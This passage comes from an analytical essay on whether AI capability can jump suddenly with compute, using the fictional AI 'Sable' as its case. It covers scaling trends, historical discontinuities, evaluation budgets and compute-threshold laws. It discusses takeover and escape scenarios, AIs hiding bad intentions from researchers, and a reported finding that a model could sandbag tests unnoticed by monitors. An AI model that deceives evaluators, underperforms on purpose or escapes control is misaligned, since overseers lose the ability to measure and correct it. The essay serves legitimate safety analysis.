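The reason is that the two designs' curves have different slopes. In the fits, loss can't fall below 1.9, however much compute a developer uses. The part above that floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 19% of that part for a transformer but only 14% for an LSTM. The difference is easy to overlook in one small experiment, but it compounds with each further tenfold increase.

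Extrapolating this to the largest models is risky. The two measurements are only a factor of thirty apart, and the paper's frontier for 2025, 2 × 10²³ operations, is several million times beyond the larger one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they studied had made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, that estimate would fall to 485, and if it were 25% larger, it would rise to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put the estimate at 6,930, about twice as high. Nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check, and another decade of work on LSTMs might have improved them.

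Most of the advances in the study gave gains that didn't grow with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and undid four improvements made since 2017, it needed only 1.33 times as much compute to perform as well, and the slope of its curve barely changed. But the two advances whose gains grew with scale account for about nine tenths of the total estimated gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A company that relied only on small trials would judge most methods fairly well but badly underrate the few that mattered most.

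The second of those advances is a better warning for Galvanic. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised favouring a larger model over more data when dividing training compute. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for how much compute the older recipe wastes gives these values.

| Training operations | Compute the older recipe needs, relative to the newer one |
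|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 times |
| 10²³ | 7.3 times |

A researcher with results from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations would have seen the difference shrink to nothing and concluded that the choice didn't matter. This is a real case in which small trials pointed the wrong way, and it took the field two years to correct the mistake. (The formula takes DeepMind's fitted curve as the truth, so the exact values are only as good as that fit.)

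It also suggests how large such a surprise might be. Trials on 20, 200 and 2,000 GPUs would cover a hundredfold range, and Galvanic's full run on 200,000 would be another hundred times larger. In the table, someone who extrapolated across the same hundredfold gap, from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹, would have been wrong by a factor of 1.8 in compute. That error matters, but it wouldn't turn a model that proves modest theorems into one that takes over the world. The error also grew gradually, so anyone who increased compute tenfold at a time would have noticed it. However, one example can't rule out a method with a much sharper bend, and these results are about training compute, not inference compute.

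Researchers have also disagreed about whether abilities emerge suddenly as models grow. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most such jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit of a sum rises smoothly from 50% to 70% to 90%. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large benchmark appeared under two metrics, one of which gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. But users often need the whole answer to be right, so a jump can matter even if a finer metric would have predicted it. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues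 found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's loss falls below a certain level, even with smooth metrics. A developer that gives partial credit in its tests will be able to predict many jumps, but probably not all of them.

### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in about 38 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record height for buildings had been rising by 2 metres a year, a new building that added 60 metres would be a jump of about 30 years.

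Ten events were each worth more than 100 years of progress and lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Another five were worth between 10 and 100 years. A further 48 departed from the group's best guess by at least 10 years, but the earlier trend in those cases was too unclear for the departure to be remarkable.

About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. Grace warns that this is at best an upper bound for technology in general, since the group picked many of the trends because they seemed jumpy. Even in this sample, a trend had on average one such jump per thousand years of records. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jump.

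The critics' claim is about what came before a jump, and several of the largest cases are informative about that.

| Jump | Weaker version that came first | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph across the Atlantic, 1858 | Telegraphs on land | At least 14 years |
| Non-stop flight across the Atlantic, 1919 | Planes with too short a range | 16 years |
| Nuclear bomb, 1945 | A secret experimental reactor in Chicago | Under 3 years |
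| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Rockets with a shorter range | 13 years |
| Superconductor at over 90 kelvin, 1987 | A related material at about 30 kelvin | About 1 year |

In each case, people with access to a weaker version could measure it, which supports Greenblatt. But the jump still happened, and the warning was sometimes short. For example, the first material in the new family of superconductors was close to the existing temperature record, and a year later another one tripled it.

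The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Planes flew faster and further every year, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so sixteen years of improvement appeared in the record at once. Parallel copies of an AI might similarly get better at sharing their work for years without finishing any task that one copy couldn't, and then pass a threshold where they can. The planes' progress was measurable in range and speed before the crossing, though. Grace thinks someone watching the trends for rockets could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles produced.

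The telegraph is a problem for the critics' argument in a different way, because even its weak first version was a jump. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month, but it was still far faster than a ship for short messages. Expecting a technology to work badly at first is therefore not always reassuring, since even a poor version may be enough.

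Some jumps happened because someone suddenly spent more. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large would be worth building. The ship lost money for years. Building it was the historical equivalent of a large step along the curve, and Galvanic's night on 200,000 GPUs would be another such step.

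Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those, at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a developer that sees a small jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

### Level and slope since 2023

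Something similar happened in AI when reasoning models arrived. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on this index and three other measures. Epoch fitted each curve to earlier models, checked how well it predicted later ones, then added a data point and repeated the test.

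On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

In Epoch AI's later figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for models without reasoning, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the gap between the reasoning line and an extension of the older line had grown to about 18 points. Roughly three quarters of that gap came from the steeper slope and the rest from the initial jump.

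A nine-month jump is small by the standards of Grace's survey, where the minimum is ten years. The estimate is also uncertain, because the low end of Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini is barely above the old trend. An index of many benchmarks hides larger jumps in particular skills, such as o1's in competition mathematics. But if parallel scaling had a similar effect, the first model to use it would be less than a year ahead of the trend, and its developer's lead would grow over the following years instead of overnight.

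However, the better version can follow quickly. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 135.8 in September 2024, and the full o1 scored 142.7 in December. At the old rate, that three-month gain would have taken more than a year.

Epoch AI is cautious about what caused the acceleration, because developers began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and long chains of thought within the same few months, and the data can't separate their effects. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It uses unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools.

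The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. In its newsletter, Epoch AI said this analysis showed the pace rising from about 8 points a year to about 15, and warned that scores from before 2023 are unreliable. If April is right, something other than the first public reasoning models started the change. A change in slope is hard to detect as it happens, and Epoch published its detailed comparison of the curves nineteen months after o1-preview came out.

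Growth in the index may have sped up again. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026 and set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The trend that Epoch AI fitted to data up to June gives 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the expected range and about five months ahead of the trend. The record rose 11.5 points in five months, from 162.5 in June, compared with the 6 points that the trend predicted.

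Some of that may come from changes to the index, since Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds new results. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, has dropped by about a point since late 2025. Two or three good models are also too few to establish a new slope. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models lead the index, so a second company was at about the same level within weeks. In the Sable story, by contrast, Galvanic has no close rival. When Hong gave the two models real tasks from Epoch's own work, neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

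METR's time horizons are a better measure for spotting a gain like Sable's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of an AI could split them up. Adding machines therefore raises the horizon only if the copies can do longer connected work together, which the book says Sable's strands can do. METR's main figure is for 50% reliability, while AISI's estimates use 80%.

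Growth in the horizons also sped up when reasoning models arrived. The horizons are one of the three measures on which Epoch found both a jump and a faster trend, and Epoch AI had earlier dated a 40% acceleration to October 2024, a month after o1-preview. The exact pace is uncertain because it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Estimates for individual models are even less certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later at about 12 hours, when the trend predicted 7. The uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 figure is large enough to explain this apparent jump.

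Measuring jumps in years of progress is misleading when growth is this fast. At METR's current doubling time, one year of progress multiplies the horizon by about 7 and three years by about 330. A three-year jump would take a model from 5 hours to around 1,600 hours, or most of a year of full-time work. That would still fall below the ten-year threshold in Grace's survey, since ten years of progress at this rate would multiply the horizon by more than 200 million. The rarity of hundred-year jumps in the history of bridges and ships is therefore little comfort, because Sable might need only a few years' progress.

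METR could not currently measure a jump of that size. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, METR warned that its tasks are too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Metavert found no later update when it checked the page on October 6, a month after OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If a company's model had reached a horizon of several months by then, METR's published results would not have shown it.

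## What the assumption changes in a takeover scenario

METR couldn't currently measure a time horizon of several months, even if a model reached it gradually. In a takeover scenario that makes the Sable assumption, the developer would also have only one night to notice the change. The table compares that scenario with one where performance follows a smooth curve.

| | With the Sable assumption | On a smooth curve |
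|---|---|---|
| Warning | One night | A forecast before the run, if the developer has measured the curve |
| Rivals | Far behind, and without the technique | Often close, and able to catch up by spending as much |
| Safety tests | Small runs reveal little about the full one | Small runs help to predict the full one |
| Hardware | A copy on a few machines loses the new ability | A copy on a few machines is weaker by a predictable amount |

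The right-hand column still allows a sudden gain in capability. If AISI's figures for hacking extrapolate, a company that suddenly used 10,000 times as much inference compute would multiply its model's time horizon by about 400. At the rate METR measures for software tasks, new models take roughly three years to improve that much. So a company could get about three years of progress in one night without any break in the curve. The company could have predicted this, but a government that hadn't seen the curve would get no more warning than in the book.

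The lead from such a run would last only until a rival with an equally good model spent as much. A night like Sable's might cost the rival around $10 million. Under the Sable assumption, the rival would also need the technique.

Close rivals may not make anyone safer. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that if AI improves continuously, people who use it will also get better at defending themselves and at research on controlling it. By contrast, Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who wrote *Contra Collier on IABIED*, sees the competing AIs in *AI 2027* mainly as a warning that a race makes it harder for people to stop in time.

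### An ability that depends on its hardware

If Sable needs 200,000 GPUs to think as it did that night, it can't take the ability along when it escapes. It used 3.2 million GPU-hours that night, so a copy on 200 GPUs would need nearly two years to do as much computing, and a copy on 20 would need 18 years. A small system can still reach the same ability slowly if the ability comes from the total amount of computation, but it may never do so if the ability comes from 200,000 strands sharing their results as they go, as in the book.

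The game of Go gives an idea of how much ability can survive such a loss. Ord describes AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its final version was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 without it. That gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, but it still played at about the level of the best humans.

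The network kept that much because it had been trained to predict what the search would find. Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable a similar way to keep some of its ability. According to the passages that AI in Context quotes, Galvanic always distils its successful models, training a smaller model to imitate the large one. Sable makes sure that the resulting "Sable-mini" turns out the way it wants, and later builds a version that specialises in biomedicine. An escaped copy would also keep the large run's results, since a proof that took 200,000 GPUs to find can be used on one. But it would make new discoveries much more slowly, so the assumption makes the rest of the takeover harder to explain, even though it makes Sable's escape easier to explain.

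Expensive inference also weakens a different takeover scenario, in which AIs win by sheer numbers. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, described one such scenario, estimating that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* finds this much less plausible if each task costs around $3,000, as it did for o3 on the ARC puzzles. Ord similarly argues that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute to perform well, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips.

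Theft becomes less attractive too, because a thief who gets the weights for free still has to pay for inference. Ord makes an exception for someone who wants very high performance on only a few tasks, such as a group seeking information about biological weapons. This protection may not last. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* estimated in early 2025 that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. If that continued, work that needed 200,000 GPUs would need the equivalent of 20 after four years.

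A system like Sable would also be easier to find than separate copies of a model. Its GPUs have to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, so they would probably have to be in one place. Separate copies that send occasional messages could run in many data centres. Ord warns that governments will learn less from watching the largest sites as more computing goes into inference.

This matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful 2024 GPUs without international monitoring. Sable's overnight run used 25,000 times as many, so a far looser limit would have covered it. The strict limit makes more sense as a precaution against better algorithms, which could let a dangerous AI run on much less hardware. Harms says he and Yudkowsky both worry about that, though he has never heard Yudkowsky suggest that the amount of compute will be irrelevant.

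### Whether the danger needs a jump

Clara Collier's review called an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves, a key part of the book's case. Harms replies that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much until it has already won, to show that their case doesn't need an explosion. He says their case doesn't depend on the new scaling law either.

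On his account, the case consists of claims that would hold however fast AI improves. AI will eventually surpass people at everything. Developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand them well enough to choose their goals. Power would be useful to an AI with almost any goal. Once an AI is able to take over, nobody can correct a mistake in its goals.

Even if capability rises smoothly, there will be a particular day when developers first have an AI that could take control and keep it. A smooth curve helps them predict that day, but not what the AI will do then. An AI that is too weak to take over has little to gain by trying, so years of good behaviour may be poor evidence about what a stronger one would do. Harms isn't sure that the first really dangerous AI will differ much from earlier ones, but the uncertainty makes him more worried.

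He compares the problem to deflecting a newly discovered asteroid. People already have spacecraft and much useful knowledge, but they would still get only one attempt. He also points out that continuous progress needn't be slow. *AI 2027* extrapolates what its forecasters saw as a predictable trend, and its scenario still includes an intelligence explosion that kills everyone.

AI in Context's video tells the story without the parallel scaling law. The video's notes list eight main differences from the book, and give similarity to current AI as at least part of the reason for six of them. In the video, Sable runs as separate copies that reason in words, has no human-like long-term memory, and fine-tunes its own weights. AI in Context made the changes to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough, not to criticize the book's realism.

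This supports Harms, since OpenAI has already run 10,000 agents together and nobody has built anything like the book's Sable. But the changes also give Galvanic more chances to notice a problem. Its staff could read reasoning written in words and messages between copies. They could also decide whether a model may change its own weights. Without the parallel law, the plot depends less on an unexplained gain in ability and more on what the company fails to check. A retelling can't show how likely such failures are, but companies have been careless often enough that it would be rash to assume they won't happen.

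### Whether gradual progress gives people more than one try

In the comments under Harms's post, Clara Collier agreed that her term for the explosion was too strong. She still thinks the story needs a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it, because Sable gains a completely new ability and desire to escape overnight. She asks why the lessons from earlier models wouldn't help to contain Sable if it were only a more intense version of them.

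She thinks gradual progress gives a strong reason to believe that people might be fine, but doesn't guarantee it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. She thinks they need the discontinuity to show that everyone *will* die, rather than that everyone might.

One commenter replied that the lessons so far are discouraging, because safeguards have repeatedly failed to carry over to new situations. For example, companies trained models in English to refuse certain requests, and the refusals didn't fully carry over to Portuguese. Collier answered that many safeguards have worked, and that most failures looked fixable with a little more effort. Another commenter disagreed about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. AI companies knew several models had this problem but couldn't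 fix it before release.

Harms answers that practice on weaker AIs is useful but doesn't count as another try. A weaker AI that attempts a takeover and fails would teach people something, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier objects that this makes the danger true by definition, because it assumes an AI that can take over the world, and a misaligned superintelligence might not be able to. Some necessary steps, such as engineering a pathogen, may require slow experiments that no amount of intelligence can replace. She expects a wide range of capability in which AIs are better than human experts but can't defeat everyone else, and the outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AIs responded.

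Harms conceded that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He thought their most important disagreement was probably about how easily a misaligned superintelligence could take over.

Barak's objection bears more directly on the Sable assumption. He doesn't believe that a safety technique will work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 GPUs. In replies to commenters, he describes a long series of models, each used in the real world and a little more capable than the last. He argues that researchers therefore only have to generalise from one model to the next, never from a harmless chatbot to a world-conquering AI. If safety methods are getting worse, he expects failures to grow over time and people to see many of them before any could be fatal.

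Barak agreed with commenters that things can change with scale, but he said that Galvanic's run wasn't a scale-up in that sense because it added one extra step of training, presumably minor compared with everything before it. He is right about the amount of training. If Galvanic had trained Sable for three months on the same machines, the night's run would add less than 1% to the total. But the run was an enormous increase in inference compute, and in the book the alarm fails during the night, before Galvanic does any further training. Barak's argument works well against the idea that one training step could suddenly give an AI new goals, but less well against the possibility that a system will think differently when it runs on far more machines.

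If the Sable assumption were true, Barak would be wrong about the 200,000 GPUs. None of the published curves shows the kind of sudden jump it assumes, so the evidence supports him for now. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't depend on a jump, though. He distinguishes between the time when people can observe a failure and learn from it and the time when a failure kills them. He writes that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

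A commenter under Barak's post describes how this could go wrong even if capability grows smoothly. In the example, AIs above a certain capability level can reliably hide bad intentions, but a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study such intentions only in AIs below the first level, and their methods would have to keep working up to the second. The commenter calls this example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible.

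Barak thinks AIs are very unlikely to keep up such a pretence for long, because they would have to hide their intentions without fail while still making mistakes at other tasks. But he thinks people might notice a series of failures, explain each one away and end up in a very bad situation. He would describe that as having many shots and missing them all.

The two sides' real disagreement is about how much people can learn from weaker AIs about one that could take over. Another commenter said it would help if current models got close to zero failures on safety tests that are within their abilities, or if researchers could fully explain how GPT-2 Small works. Neither has anything to do with jumps, but the Sable assumption does affect the dispute, because it removes the intermediate systems that Collier and Barak expect to learn from. Without that assumption, researchers will have those systems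 to study, and the question is whether they will study them well enough. A commenter who defended the book thought a gradual approach would probably work if it took the lessons of nuclear reactors, space probes and computer security seriously, but he mostly saw people using gradualism as a reason not to bother.

### What a small budget hides

Intermediate systems are only useful if someone tests them at the strength people will run them at. Some safety judgements already depend on the absence of a jump. In late 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models, at least for the risks of automating AI research or spreading without permission. Its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was on trend, and METR saw no changes to its architecture, training incentives or access that would matter for these risks. That reasoning is reasonable for an ordinary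 new model, but it wouldn't have cleared Sable, which had a new architecture and a new training method.

Tests can also miss what a model does with parallel compute. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it offered a "pro" setting that used more parallel compute. The company treated its safety tests of the ordinary version as strong proxies for the pro setting and didn't repeat most of them. It did run its biological tests in the pro setting, because the ordinary version was near an important risk threshold and the extra compute might have made a difference.

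Token budgets in 2025 and 2026 varied widely, even for the same benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro allowed between 473,000 and 16 million tokens per attempt, a 34-fold range. The table compares several budgets with the 2.5 million tokens that AISI used to estimate the trend in hacking ability.

| Test or run | Tokens | Multiple of 2.5 million |
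|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, original tests in 2024 | 100,000 | 0.04 |
| FrontierMath, common budget in 2025 | 1 million | 0.4 |
| AISI's trend estimates, February 2026 | 2.5 million | 1 |
| AISI's larger hacking tests, March 2026 | 50 million | 20 |
| The Last Ones, 2026 | 100 million | 40 |
| MirrorCode, 2026 | 1 billion | 400 |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, September 2026 | 130 billion | 52,000 |
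| Sable's night | 1.15 trillion vectors | 460,000 |

The first six rows are budgets for one attempt by one agent, and the last two are totals for all the agents that worked together. Even so, a test with 2.5 million tokens measures a model at a tiny fraction of the strength a rich company can give it.

Such a gap can change a safety decision. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Someone who saw only the 5% result might conclude that the model was far from a dangerous level.

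Tests with small token budgets also understate how fast models are improving. In AISI's data on models from the past year, the trend in hacking horizons is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months.

One reason is that small budgets cut off the longest tasks first. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A test capped at 2.5 million tokens therefore can't show whether a model could do a week's work. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Token use on tasks that models could already solve fell less consistently, so a small budget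 would miss much of the progress.

Evaluators can afford to do better than this. The hacking suite in the study by McFadyen and colleagues has 71 tasks, each attempted five times. At AISI's reported average of $10 per attempt, testing one model with up to 50 million tokens would cost about $3,600. But giving every attempt as much compute as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes would cost almost $1 billion. No evaluator will pay for that, so predictions about the largest runs have to come from smaller ones.

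A few very large tests could still check those predictions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends running a small number of long, realistic tests to complement benchmarks. With so few tests, people can step in when an agent runs into a technical fault unrelated to the ability being tested, which would be impractical across hundreds of tasks. The paper also warns that benchmarks can make models look too capable, because any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be trained on.

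AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also working on ways to forecast the results of high-budget runs from low-budget ones. In July, MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported that the institute had advised policymakers to interpret a model's cyber risks in light of the budget behind the estimate. McFadyen and colleagues also want evaluators to publish whole curves and compare models at matching budgets.

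These methods assume that a model does its best on the small tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests, the model could deliberately underperform without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, so the test result is weak evidence that it would hide its abilities unprompted. But the result does mean that a flat curve isn't always proof of a weak model.

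### Rules that count only training compute

Laws have mostly classified AI systems by their training compute. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as did a since-rescinded US executive order. Ord points out that more inference compute can make a model below such a threshold perform like models above it. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference compute.

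A much smaller increase might matter in Europe. By the figures that Jones, MIRI and Ord give, ten times as much training compute is equivalent to between 15 and 32 times as much inference compute. AISI's larger token limit for hacking tasks is 20 times its smaller one, which is within that range. So a model trained with a tenth of the European threshold's compute might match one at the threshold if its user allowed it 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, but only on tasks where the extra inference still helps.

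Sable would pose a different problem for these rules. Galvanic probably used far more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, so the law would have covered the model. But the dangerous run happened inside the company. Ord notes that the European threshold requires oversight only when a company puts a model on the EU market, and Galvanic hadn't released Sable.

Counting the night's computation as training wouldn't help much. If each GPU did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100 in training, the whole night would come to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold. By Binder's estimate, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about a fifteenth of that threshold. A rule meant to cover large inference runs would need its own, much lower limit.

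Ord wants to keep training thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still take a lot of compute to train. He suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to use a lot of inference, though this would complicate the rules. Regulators could also rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's AI Office can classify a model by its capabilities, but California's law doesn't allow this. The code of practice for the European act already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

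Ord thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose the current capabilities of their unreleased models and any plans to improve those models soon. OpenAI has gone further in one respect. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment tests that a model has to pass before staff can use it internally, followed by a period of restricted use. Automatic monitoring covers all internal work in which the model uses tools, and it alerts people who can stop a run.

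OpenAI adopted these measures after a security incident and after it realised that Astra might reach its highest level of cyber risk. Galvanic would have run similar tests before the night on 200,000 GPUs, which is the right time for them. If capability rose smoothly with compute, Galvanic could have tested Sable at several compute budgets and estimated what it could do in the full run. Under the Sable assumption, Sable could have passed all of those tests honestly and still been dangerous by morning.
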